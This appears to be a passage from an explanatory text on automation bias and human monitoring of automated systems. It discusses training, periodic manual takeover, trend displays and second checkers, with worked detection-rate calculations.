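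Five of those 11 had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have paid little attention to what they saw. A record that an operator opened the right displays therefore does not prove that they confirmed anything. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had also checked everything relevant.

These results are consistent with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias, because practice reduced the students' errors but didn't eliminate them. The students also practiced on the same kind of failure they were tested on, while a real machine may fail in a way the trainers did not foresee.

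Realistic practice is hard to arrange when failures are rare. If an aid misses 1 fault in 1,000, a trainee would need to handle about 1,000 faults to see one miss on average. Trainers therefore have to exaggerate the failure rate in training, and should tell operators the real rate so that they don't make needless checks.

### Returning the task to the operator

Operators can also stay alert by doing the automated task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three half-hour sessions, using the same three flight-simulation tasks as the earlier engine-monitoring experiments. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only the participants who had monitored poorly took it over. The engine task stayed automated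 throughout for everyone else.

All groups caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more failures than before once the automation was back on. The benefit lasted into the remaining 40 minutes, but the experiment can't show whether it would last a week.

The manual period may have reminded participants what a malfunction looks like, or it may have broken a habit of ignoring the gauges. If the main benefit was the reminder, a short demonstration might work as well. The increase in detections doesn't by itself show whether participants became better at recognizing failures or only more willing to report them.

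Ten minutes of manual work in 90 is a minor drawback in a laboratory, but it could be dangerous if the automation does the job much more safely than the operator. Returning the task only to people who monitor poorly would reduce this risk. However, a supervisor would first have to identify them, and there are few chances to do so when the machine rarely fails. The organization would probably have to simulate failures to test its operators.

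### Displays of trends and expected values

A trend display can make a slow fault visible before any single reading looks odd. The bearing from the discussion of latent faults warms by 0.1°C a day, while its daily readings vary by about 1°C. Comparing two successive readings gives a d′ of only about 0.07, which is almost useless. Fitting a straight line to 30 daily readings gives a d′ of about 4.7 if the daily variations are independent. Because the display makes the evidence clearer, the operator can catch more faults without raising more false alarms.

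A line showing the expected reading would help operators who don't know what is normal, such as how hot a pump should be at half load. But if the software calculates the expected reading from the faulty sensor's own data, it may match the sensor's reading when both are wrong. The expected reading has to come from independent measurements to help confirm a fault.

People also have to look at the display. The students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues could open a graph of the last four minutes for several quantities, but most still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They had to click to see each item, which disappeared after ten seconds. A permanent display would be easier to check, but it would take up space and add to what the operator has to watch.

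### A second person

A second person may notice signs that the first has missed or explained away. Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, argues that teams can attend to more cues, draw on a wider range of expertise and work in parallel. But he thinks teams can also become less alert, hide early signs of trouble and make those signs harder to interpret, so they don't necessarily detect problems better than individuals.

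Suppose two people each catch 60% of faults and raise false alarms on 5% of checks of a healthy machine. If their judgments are independent and either can raise a concern, together they catch 84% of faults and raise false alarms on just under 10% of those checks. One person who reported weaker suspicions, until they raised as many false alarms as the pair, would catch about 73% of faults. Roughly half of the gain from adding the second person comes from reporting more readily, and the rest comes from their independent evidence.

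People may check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. If each person's detection rate falls below about 37%, the pair will catch fewer faults than one attentive person would alone. A colleague who hears the first person's explanation before looking at the evidence may make the same mistake. To help confirm a fault, the second person should look at the evidence before hearing the diagnosis, and preferably use a measurement the first has not relied on.
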